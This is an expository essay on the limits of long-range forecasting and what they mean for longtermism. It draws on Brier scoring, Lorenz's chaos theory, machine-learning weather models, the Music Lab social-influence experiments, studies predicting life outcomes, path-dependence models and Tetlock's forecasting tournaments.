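# How far ahead can the effects of our actions be predicted? Forecasting evidence and the case for longtermist work

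## The question, and how a forecast is scored

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects on the far future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a strong form, in which impact on the far future matters more than any other feature of what we do today. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, who edited the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), put it more loosely, counting efforts to make the distant future go better among today's most important moral priorities. Much of the argument is numerical. If ten billion people live in each century and humanity lasts another million years, a hundred trillion people are still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point then saves a million lives in expectation, meaning the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability. Greaves and MacAskill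 think that such actions are available, and name asteroid tracking, pandemic preparation, and research and policy work on AI safety.

The arithmetic is useful only if someone can tell, at least roughly, which actions lower the risk, and sceptics doubt that anyone can. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that we cannot justifiably believe that any action open to us will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. The doubt is much older than longtermism. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) wrote that nobody who weighs effects rationally would base a choice on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". He added that we usually think we have acted rationally if we secure a balance of good within a few years, months or days.

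Moore also saw that this is awkward for people who care only about the near term. Someone who picks the action with the better results over ten years assumes that later results will not reverse the balance, and complete ignorance of the far future does not support that assumption. He thought it might be defended on the grounds that the effects of a single action seem to spread out and weaken with time, until whatever we do now "will be all the same a hundred years hence" as far as anything greatly good or bad is concerned. But he said this still had to be proved. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, quotes part of the passage as a concise statement of the objection, which he then models formally.

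These writers have different timescales in mind. Greaves and MacAskill place the start of the far future about a hundred years from now and Tarsney places it a thousand years from now, while Schwitzgebel is writing about a billion years from now. Someone could accept everything Schwitzgebel says about the year one billion and still think we know how to improve the year 2300.

### State, effect and sign

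"Nobody can see that far" may be a claim about any of three predictions: what the world will be like at some date (a *state forecast*), how the world with an action will differ from the world without it (an *effect forecast*), or whether the action's total effect is good or bad (its *sign*).

A doctor may be able to predict one of these things without another: what will happen to a patient, what difference a treatment will make, and whether that difference is good for him. She cannot say when a sixty-year-old with high blood pressure will die, but she knows from trials that the tablets she prescribes lower his chance of a stroke. She is also quite sure that he will be dead in eighty years with or without the tablets, though she may have no idea how they will affect the date of his death. If he has advanced cancer, and a drug adds three months of life on average along with constant nausea,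 she can forecast the drug's effect rather well and still not know whether it is good for him. If he gives up smoking, she can be confident that this is good for his health without knowing how many years he will gain.

The effect of an action is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the outcome if we act and Y₀ is the outcome if we do not. A state forecast predicts whichever outcome happens, so it has to account for everything else that influences that outcome. An effect can be easier to forecast because events that would change both outcomes by the same amount cancel out. But only one of the outcomes ever happens, so researchers cannot observe the effect directly. They have to estimate it from a comparison group, and over long periods there may not be one.

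In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, David Rhys Bernard distinguishes "state" forecasts, which predict what the world will be like, from "impact" forecasts, which predict the effects of an action. He notes that almost all earlier research concerns states. This is a serious gap, because the longtermist's claim is about effects. An astronomer who finds an asteroid on course for Earth does not need to know who will govern France in 2500 to know that deflecting it would matter then. So experts' failure to foresee wars and elections is direct evidence against our ability to forecast states, but it takes a further argument to show that we can't forecast effects either.

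The sign is the most demanding of the three because it depends on every consequence, including those nobody has thought of. Preventing extinction, for example, is good overall only if the future it allows is worth having. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people will, on average, have lives of significantly positive welfare. Some philosophers think we lack adequate grounds for judging whether any action is good overall, which they call cluelessness.

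### Effects that last and effects that wash out

An action can matter in a thousand years only if some difference it makes lasts that long. *Persistence* is the continuation of such a difference long after the action. Greaves and MacAskill base their case on "persistent states", which are conditions that can be expected to last extremely long once the world enters them. Extinction is their clearest example, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. If the world might soon settle into a better or a worse persistent state, and we can shift the odds between them, the benefit does not fade as benefits usually do.

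An effect can be persistent and predictable without being important. Tarsney imagines burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. One can be reasonably confident that it will still be there in a million years, and that it would not have been there otherwise.

The opposite of persistence is *washing out*, the shrinking of an action's effects, or of their expected value, towards zero over time. Moore conjectured that the effects themselves become trifling. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, considers expected value. If predictability declines quickly enough as we look further into the future, near-term consequences may decide the choice between actions even though the stakes are higher further out. An action might change the year 2500 enormously, but the expected value of that change could still be close to zero because the person choosing has no idea whether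 it will be for better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill reject the claim that actual effects die away, but they take the claim about expected value much more seriously and accept that it holds for some decisions.

### The Brier score and its baseline

Measuring how fast predictability declines requires a way to score forecasts. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

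The squaring has a purpose. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster states f, her expected score works out as

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the second term. The first is smallest when f equals p, so she does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

A forecaster needs two abilities to score well. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely, about a fifth occur. *Resolution* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. If ten of a hundred countries will have a coup, a forecaster who says 10% for each country has perfect calibration but no resolution, and scores 0.09. Another says 40% for twenty countries, eight of which have a coup, and 2.5% for the other eighty,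 two of which do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she gets a better score, 0.0675, because she has partly separated the countries that have coups from those that do not.

The first forecaster in this example used only the *base rate*, the frequency of the event over the period. It is a natural baseline because anyone with a record of past cases can try to estimate it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. In most cases he had no baseline to compare them with, so he could not tell how difficult they had been.

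A baseline matters even more when we compare short forecasts with long ones. Suppose that 3% of the countries on a watch list acquire nuclear weapons within five years and 12% within twenty-five. A forecaster who always gives the true base rate scores 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029 on the five-year questions and 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106 on the twenty-five-year questions. Her error more than triples, although she shows no skill at telling countries apart over either period. It grows because the event has more time to happen, which moves its probability closer to 50% and makes each case more uncertain. Over longer periods the error can shrink again. An event with a steady 1% chance each year has a 95% chance of happening within three centuries, and always forecasting 95% would score about 0.05.

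*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in real forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock's project asked specialists and others how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The team scored the answers in 2022.

| Years ahead | Base rate | Score for always stating the base rate | Score for always saying "no change" | Specialists' score |
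|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The specialists' raw error was more than twice as large at 25 years as at 5, but it fell from level with the baseline for the same period to half of it. This is weak evidence that their foresight improved with distance, because only one of the 42 five-year questions ended in a change, which left hardly any room to show skill at that range. The baseline was also hard to beat, because Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from frequencies that nobody could have known in 1997.

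The *predictability horizon* is the time ahead at which forecasts of a given quantity stop beating a simple baseline such as the base rate. It differs between quantities. Small errors ruin a weather forecast within weeks, while some events on cosmological scales follow regular courses for billions of years. The horizon also depends on the baseline. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, places it where forecasts become no better than random guessing, which is a lenient test for rare events. Someone who knows only that 12% of the countries on a list will change can give each a 12% chance and get a Brier score of 0.106. This beats the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though she knows nothing beyond the base rate.

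Matching the period does not remove every distortion, because people choose which questions to ask. On two public forecasting websites, niplav found that forecasts on questions with longer time spans were, if anything, very slightly more accurate, perhaps because people ask about distant dates mainly when the answer looks easy. A fairer test compares predictions of the same outcome made from different lengths of time ahead. Bernard does this in a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, for instance by comparing predictions of a deworming programme's ten-year effect made from two and six years of data.

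Effects of this kind are quantities, so we can score a forecast by squaring the difference between the predicted effect and the measured one. We can't do this for forecasts of whether an action's total consequences are good or bad on balance, at any time horizon, because nobody will ever be able to add them all up.

Another weakness of the Brier score, which matters for extinction and other catastrophes, is that it barely distinguishes a forecaster who gives a disaster a 1% chance from one who gives it 0.01%. Both score almost 0 if the disaster doesn't happen and almost 1 if it does. For extreme risks, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. After a disaster, the two forecasters would score about 4.6 and 9.2. But this difference appears only after the disaster has happened, so a long run of good scores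 in years without one is weak evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate.

### From decades to centuries

The forecasts that researchers have scored mostly reach from a few days to about 25 years ahead, and many cover less than five years. People use these results in arguments about outcomes centuries away because they have no better evidence. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts with horizons beyond a century, and he prefers to call the forecasts in Muehlhauser's survey "medium-term". Tetlock's participants gave probabilities for nuclear war over a hundred years, but the last of those forecasts won't be due for scoring until 2097.

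Extending a forecasting record from decades to centuries requires an assumption about how accuracy declines over time, and that assumption can affect the result more than the data do. Using the same set of about 44,000 forecasts, niplav got a horizon of 18 years from one type of curve and 75 days from another. Rethink Priorities took errors in predicting the results of trials over 1 to 20 years and projected them across centuries. Bernard acknowledges that this takes strong simplifying assumptions, and that the range of answers becomes very wide if the errors can grow along a curve instead of a straight line.

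The projection could be wrong in either direction. A quantity that moves slowly enough to look predictable over 25 years, such as a national border, may be close to random over 300. But if an action moves the world into a persistent state, its effect may last long past the point where we can forecast anything else about the world. Anyone defending the step from decades to centuries has to say which of these is the better guide for the action in question.

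## Theory and experiments on how small causes change societies

How quickly forecasts get worse over longer periods depends on what happens to small differences in a system's starting state. In some systems these differences fade or stay small, so a rough measurement of the present is enough for a rough forecast. In others they grow until nothing in the forecast is right. Most of the theory of how they grow comes from meteorology.

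### Sensitive dependence

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, considered equations in which the present state fixes every later state exactly. Suppose such a system stays within limits, as temperature and air pressure do, and never settles into a repeating cycle. Because its range is limited, it will eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow its earlier path indefinitely, and so repeat itself. Small differences must therefore grow in a system that never repeats, a property called *sensitive dependence*. Lorenz concluded that any error in observing the present may make an acceptable forecast of the distant future impossible. He also used a computer to study an example with three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. All the solutions were unstable, and almost none repeated.

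If an error starts at size δ and grows at a constant proportional rate λ, its size after time t is δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the typical difference between two states picked at random. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose that errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and that the initial error is 1% of Δ. Then T is 4.6 divided by 0.35, or about 13 days. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the instruments would add ln(10)/λ, or 6.6 days, however accurate they already were. A forecast for a year ahead would need an initial error of about 10⁻⁵⁵ times Δ.

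The formula simplifies in two ways. Errors grow more slowly once they are large, so the last stretch before they reach Δ takes longer than the formula implies. More importantly, very small errors may grow much faster than larger ones. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, modelled a fluid in which small eddies disturb larger ones, which disturb larger ones still. An error in the smallest eddies quickly spreads to the next size up. Suppose that halving the initial error gains two days of useful forecast, halving it again gains one day, and the next halving gains half a day. If this pattern continues, the total gain can never exceed four days, however small the error becomes. Lorenz found a limit of this kind at every scale. With values chosen to resemble the Earth's atmosphere, the limit was about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few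 days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue in *The real butterfly effect* that Lorenz used the phrase "butterfly effect" for this absolute barrier to prediction, and that people who use it for sensitive dependence in general misunderstand it. If the sensitive dependence Lorenz described in 1963 were the only limit, we could in principle forecast as far ahead as we liked by measuring accurately enough.

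### Recent tests of the two-week limit

Meteorologists have long put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 study, in which Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later, much more detailed simulations gave limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

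Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on reconstructions of the weather from 1979 to 2015. For 732 starting times in 2020, two per day, they searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would bring GraphCast's forecast closer to the weather that followed. The changes they found were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere, and they cut the forecast's squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim based the search on the following 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33.

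No forecaster could have made these predictions at the time, because the search for starting conditions uses data on the later weather. Vonich and Hakim wanted to show that a model can compute a month of real weather from some set of starting conditions. They reason that no such conditions should exist if errors at the smallest scales wipe out all predictability within two weeks.

A search with so much freedom can find starting conditions that make a faulty model forecast accurately by offsetting its errors. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim fed the same adjusted conditions into a different machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather. Its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the gain was specific to GraphCast. In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting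 conditions alone and adjusted a small part of the model instead. This improved the ten-day forecasts by about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. Fitting a separate correction to the model for each day improved the forecasts further, but also made it more likely that the corrections merely fitted the particular weather of those days. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day result reflects a longer limit on predictability in the atmosphere itself.

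*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that models like GraphCast lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The researchers trained twelve neural networks on a simple artificial system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data reproduced something like the rapid growth of tiny errors in the true system, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The pattern also appeared in Pangu-Weather, where the version that moves forward a day at a time kept its skill for 9.3 days, compared with two days for the version that moves an hour at a time.

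So Vonich and Hakim found that weather could be predicted about a month ahead in a model that lacks the mechanism behind the two-week limit. They reply that the starting conditions reproduced real weather, and that small scales may affect large ones only weakly. Simulations of two winter storms by Durran and Gingrich (2014) give the second point some support. They suggest that errors at large scales often limit regional forecasts more than errors that spread up from the smallest scales. The dispute is still open, but for someone interested in the next century it hardly matters whether day-to-day weather becomes unpredictable after two weeks or five.

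### Why climate is easier than weather

We can sometimes predict the distribution of outcomes without being able to predict which outcome will occur at a given time. For example, we can't predict whether it will rain in Chicago on 14 July three years from now, but we can predict that the month will be warmer than January. The error in a weather forecast stops growing once it is as large as the typical difference between two random days in the same season. It never grows large enough to make July look like January, because the seasons depend on the Earth's orbit and tilt, which small disturbances in the air don't affect.

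Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. Whether the next century will be colder than this one is a question for prediction of the first kind. How the climate with twice as much carbon dioxide would differ from the climate without it is a question for prediction of the second kind. We can answer the second question without knowing whether carbon dioxide will double or what the weather will be on any date. The answer is an effect forecast, and climate models have a fairly good record on similar questions.

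Lorenz was less optimistic than this record might suggest. He pointed out that the weather varies much more within one climate than the average varies between climates, so the difference between small samples from two climates may look nothing like the true difference. Ocean temperatures also drift over years, and Lorenz thought the climate might stay in one regime for a very long time and then switch to another for no obvious external reason. These slow changes make state forecasts easier, since the next decade will probably resemble this one. But they also make one decade a poor sample of the climate's long-run behavior, so researchers need a much longer record to measure the effect of anything. Lorenz concluded that, in general, the easier the climate is to predict in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second.

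This problem is severe for historians. If a society stays much the same for two centuries after a reform, they can't tell from that alone whether the reform kept it that way.

### What chaos does to the effect of an action

Effects can be easier to forecast than states because shared influences cancel out, but chaos removes this advantage over time. Suppose that Y₁ and Y₀, the outcomes with and without an action, each have variance σ², and that the correlation between them is ρ. The variance of the effect is then

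Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Soon after a small action, the world with it and the world without it are nearly identical, so their correlation, ρ, is close to 1 and the variance of the effect is close to zero. As small differences grow, ρ falls. When it reaches 0.5, the effect is as uncertain as the state of the world. When it reaches zero, the two outcomes are like separate draws from the range of things that might have happened, and the variance of the effect is 2σ², twice that of the state.

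The average effect may still be knowable. Suppose that July afternoon temperatures in a town have a standard deviation of 4°C, and that extra carbon dioxide raises their average by 3°C. After several decades, the day-to-day weather in a world with the extra carbon dioxide is unrelated to the weather in a world without it. The temperature difference between the two worlds on a given July afternoon averages 3°C but has a standard deviation of 5.7°C. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the afternoon will be cooler in the world with more carbon dioxide about 30% of the time. Climatologists can still know that the average is 3°C higher there, and farmers can still suffer because of it.

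Most actions have a much smaller average effect. If a local policy cools the average afternoon by a hundredth of a degree, the chance that a given afternoon will be cooler with the policy than without it is about 50.07%. Nobody could identify an afternoon that the policy had cooled. Someone who maximises expected value should still count the hundredth of a degree, since expected value depends on the average. Some philosophers add that the remaining, unpredictable effects cancel out and can be ignored, but others deny this.

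To find an average effect, researchers need either a trustworthy theory of the system or a lot of cases. Climatologists have the physics of radiation, and they can run their models many times. No such theory exists for a whole society, so researchers may need a very large number of cases. To estimate an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, with a standard error half the size of the effect, they would have to compare about 800 independent worlds with the action to 800 without it. For an effect of a hundredth of a standard deviation, they would need about 80,000 of each.

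The formula also assumes that both outcomes stay equally variable. An action that prevents extinction breaks this assumption, because without the action the population would be zero and stay there. The action's effect on population is therefore positive for as long as humanity survives.

### Running the same market eight times

Tetlock has used butterfly effects to explain why experts fail to foresee political events more than a few years away. But to show that societies are as sensitive to small causes as the weather is, researchers would have to start the same society several times and see whether it turned out differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this for a very small part of social life. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they built a website, known as the Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download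 48 songs by unknown bands. They recruited most of the participants through a site for teenagers.

The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to an "independent" group or to one of eight "worlds". People in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in a world also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world. The researchers ran two experiments, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in each independent group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top, which made their popularity much more noticeable.

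Salganik and colleagues used how much the independent group liked each song as a measure of its quality, because people in that group couldn't see what others were doing. They measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between pairs of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance even without social influence, so they also split the independent group at random into halves of about 700 people, a thousand times, and measured the difference between the halves.

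In both experiments, the eight worlds differed more than the halves of the independent group did, and they differed most in the second experiment, where people could see popularity more easily. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues concluded that this unpredictability is "inherent to the process", and that more information about the songs or the listeners would not remove it.

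That goes slightly beyond what the experiment can show. The eight worlds had different visitors arriving in different orders, so someone who knew each visitor's exact tastes and place in the queue might have been much better at predicting the winners. But nobody has that information in advance, so the conclusion holds in practice. Nor is the result limited to teenagers. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the second experiment with 2,930 new participants, most aged 35 or over, and found much the same.

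In a related experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let songs build up real download counts and then reversed them once, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the best songs gradually recovered, and the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order. The reversal also led people to download less music.

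The Music Lab experiments ran for a few months in a market with 48 songs and no critics, advertising or discussion among friends. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which would make success there even harder to predict. But real markets may also have more ways of correcting mistakes, which the experiments could not test.

### Predicting retweets, lives and public opinion

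Outside experiments, researchers see only one history. They can measure how much of the variation in an outcome a good model can predict, usually with R². R² is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how many times people would share a post on Twitter. They chose this problem because Twitter data are so plentiful that if social success is predictable anywhere, it should be predictable there. They collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, then trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. The models used only information available before each post appeared.

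Facts about the content predicted very little, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, raised the R² to nearly 0.2. Adding how widely the person's earlier posts had been shared raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 among the posts with the fullest data. Nothing else helped much, and this past sharing alone predicted almost as well as all the information combined.

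Martin and colleagues asked whether the remaining half is luck. They define luck as the variation in success among posts of equal "skill", which covers all the stable traits of a post and its author that affect success. Even a perfect model could not predict this variation. They think much of the unexplained half is luck, because adding all the other details to one crude measure improved predictions so little. However, all their models may have lacked the same important facts, such as what else was in the news that hour. The team also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million accounts, where they set the rules. With perfect knowledge of a uniform system, predictions could be much more accurate than any they had achieved on Twitter. Accuracy fell substantially if they made small errors in estimating a post's appeal, or if posts varied slightly in appeal.

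Prediction is easier after something has begun to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) waited until a post had reached a certain number of shares, then predicted whether it would reach the median final size for posts that had got that far. Guessing would be right about half the time, and their models did much better. Martin and colleagues call this kind of prediction "peeking". A marketer can use it to decide which campaign to put more money into, but not what to create in the first place. People hoping to influence the distant future often have to choose what to do before anything has begun to spread.

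Predictions about individual lives over longer periods have been less accurate. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers held back some of the age-15 results to test the predictions. The best models reached an R² of about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the household's material hardship, but only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and whether a parent lost a job. The most complex machine-learning methods did only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert. Different teams also tended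 to make errors about the same families, so the failures had little to do with the choice of method.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They combined the interviews with a standard way of splitting up a model's average squared error. If X stands for the recorded facts about a family, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction, then

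E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²].

The first term on the right is the variation among families whose recorded facts are identical, which no method can reduce without new facts. The second is the error from having too few families, or too rigid a model, to learn the best prediction from the facts available. Lundberg and colleagues found plausible sources of both. Some things that changed children's lives happened after the last survey. Others had already happened, but the survey did not cover them or measured them badly.

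Statisticians call the first term "irreducible", but it is irreducible only for a given questionnaire. R² can be low even in a world without chaos. If a survey misses stable facts that account for 80% of the differences between children, for example, R² can't go above 0.2. Neither the Twitter study nor the Fragile Families Challenge can rule this out. To find chaos, researchers would have to show that cases which start out almost identical drift apart over time, and that better measurement lets them predict only a little further ahead. No one has shown this for a whole society.

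Averages over millions of people might be easier to predict than single lives, since individual accidents tend to cancel. The Forecasting Collaborative, led by Igor Grossmann, tested this with two tournaments in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In the first, 86 teams of social scientists received past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and forecast each month of the following year. In the second, 120 teams made forecasts after six more months of data. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical rules, such as extending a straight line or assuming no change, or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had published on the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data.

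The forecast year began in spring 2020, just after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and may have been unusually hard to predict. Some of the quantities also change slowly, so assuming no change gives a small error and leaves experts little room to improve on it. Under the definition used here, the average social scientist's predictability horizon was less than a year, even though repeating last month's figure for a slow-moving quantity might have come close to the truth. These were also state forecasts, so the teams had to predict future life satisfaction but not how much a particular policy would change it.

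### Path dependence and negative feedback

Political scientists have a theory of why small early events could matter for a long time. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) explains it with an urn that contains one red ball and one black one. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws have a large influence because each one changes the odds of all the later ones. Once the urn holds 100 balls, the number of red ones is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99, and the proportion has nearly stopped changing. The proportion at which it will settle is easy to predict after a few hundred draws, although nobody can predict it before the first.

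Pierson thinks politics often works this way. People who set up an institution put a lot of money and effort into it at the start, learn how to use it and make plans that depend on others using it too, so switching becomes harder every year. Those who win power early can also rewrite the rules in their own favour. He takes much of this from the economist Brian Arthur, who had used the same idea to explain why a technology can dominate a market even if a rival was potentially better.

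Arthur and Pierson both contrast this process with negative feedback, in which a change provokes reactions that undo it. In Arthur's example, high oil prices in the 1970s encouraged people to save energy and companies to look for more oil, and by the early 1980s prices were falling again. The urn shows negative feedback if the person instead adds a ball of the *opposite* colour after each draw, because a surplus of red then makes the next ball added more likely to be black. By the time the urn holds about 100 balls, the share of red is within six percentage points of a half roughly 95% of the time. The order of the early draws hardly affects the result, so anyone can forecast it without knowing what was drawn.

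Critics of path dependence, such as the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argue that negative feedback usually dominates when the stakes are high. If a society is stuck with a technology much worse than an available alternative, someone can make a profit by helping people switch. Pierson accepts that this limits the argument for path dependence in markets, but thinks the correction is weaker in politics. Voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, politicians rarely look far beyond the next election, and there is often no competing institution to switch to. Both sides have good examples, but neither the urn model nor the Music Lab experiment can show which process dominates for constitutions or moral beliefs over three hundred years.

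The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the distant future. Adding one extra red ball to Pierson's urn at the start raises red's expected final share from 50% to 67%, and its chance of ending up with a majority from 50% to 75%. The final share is still very hard to predict, but the extra ball's average effect is large, lasting and exactly known. In the urn with negative feedback, the final share is easy to predict, but the extra ball has almost no lasting effect. By the time that urn holds 100 balls, red's expected lead has shrunk to a fiftieth of a ball.

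An extra ball has less effect when it is added later. Once Pierson's urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, adding a red ball raises the expected share of red by only about half a percentage point. This gives longtermists a reason to look for institutions and technologies that are still new. But we can calculate the average effect for the urn because the person adding the ball knows the rule and can see the ball's colour. Someone who helps to found an institution doesn't know how strongly it will reinforce itself or what it will be used for in three hundred years, so she can't calculate the average effect of founding it.

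## Forecasting tournaments that ran for years or decades

Because researchers cannot rerun history, they have to measure how far ahead people can predict by collecting forecasts, waiting and scoring them. The best-known attempt in politics is Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, which began in the 1980s. People often cite it as proof that experts know nothing about the future.

### What Expert Political Judgment found

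Tetlock asked specialists about four countries each, two inside their field and two outside it, so the same people were experts on some questions and educated outsiders on others. The questions covered about 60 countries and subjects such as elections, economic growth and defence spending. Most questions offered three possible answers. For example, a forecaster might have to say how likely the largest party in a parliament was to lose, keep or strengthen its majority over the next two elections. The forecasters knew that Tetlock would score their answers but keep their names secret.

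Most forecasts looked 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 years ahead. When Tetlock published his book on the project in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones. He reported scores for two groups, one of forecasts for one or two years ahead and one of forecasts for three to five years ahead plus the few longer ones. Muehlhauser reprints the scores in the notes to his article for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The table converts them to percentages using Tetlock's rule of thumb.

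| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Outsiders, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Outsiders, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Accuracy, shown in the last column, was about a fifth lower on the longer forecasts for experts and hardly lower for outsiders. A score of zero would mean accuracy no better than chance. Many readers believe that accuracy fell that far, and Tetlock is partly responsible, because he wrote in a 2015 book with Dan Gardner that it "declined toward chance five years out". This is true, but it doesn't mean that accuracy reached chance. Muehlhauser had often heard that expert accuracy declines this way, and he writes that the drop was smaller than he had assumed.

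Tetlock and colleagues stand by the project's findings that experts struggled to beat people from other fields and had trouble beating base rates when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But they now reject the popular conclusion that the project showed experts do no better than chimps throwing darts. They also reject the popular conclusion that it showed forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it contained almost no data on longer periods.

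These findings are consistent because random guessing, which gives each of three possible answers a one-in-three chance, is much easier to beat than a base rate. For example, someone who read in a reference book that the governing party had kept its majority in 60% of past elections could beat random guessing without knowing anything about the next election. So by the definition used here, the predictability horizon for many of these quantities may well have been under five years, even though the experts did better than chance throughout.

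### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project entered a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, but some looked more than a year ahead. A chart from the project's unpublished final report, included in the notes to Muehlhauser's article, plots accuracy against the time left before a question closed. Accuracy here is roughly the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

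About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance. "Superforecasters", whom the project had picked for their exceptional accuracy on earlier questions, did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, though he says nobody can know that from a chart that covers one year.

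A curve like this can make foresight seem to fade faster than it does. Many tournament questions ask whether something will happen *by* a certain date. Suppose the question is whether a large earthquake will strike a region by the end of December, and the risk is the same every month. In January, forecasters have twelve months of risk to consider. By November they know what happened in the first ten, so they can usually give a confident answer and get a good score without having become any better at predicting earthquakes. The far end of the chart also depends on the minority of questions that stayed open for over a year, and these may have differed from the rest.

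### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The 25-year forecasts from Expert Political Judgment came due by 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues' analysis of them is a rare, though small, scored test over such a long period. In 1988, 13 people, including four specialists on nuclear weapons, forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997, 34 people, including 11 specialists, answered the same question for a slightly different list of countries. The 1997 group also forecast which countries would lose territory to a secession or have their borders redrawn, and nine of them had written on civil wars, secession or border disputes. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

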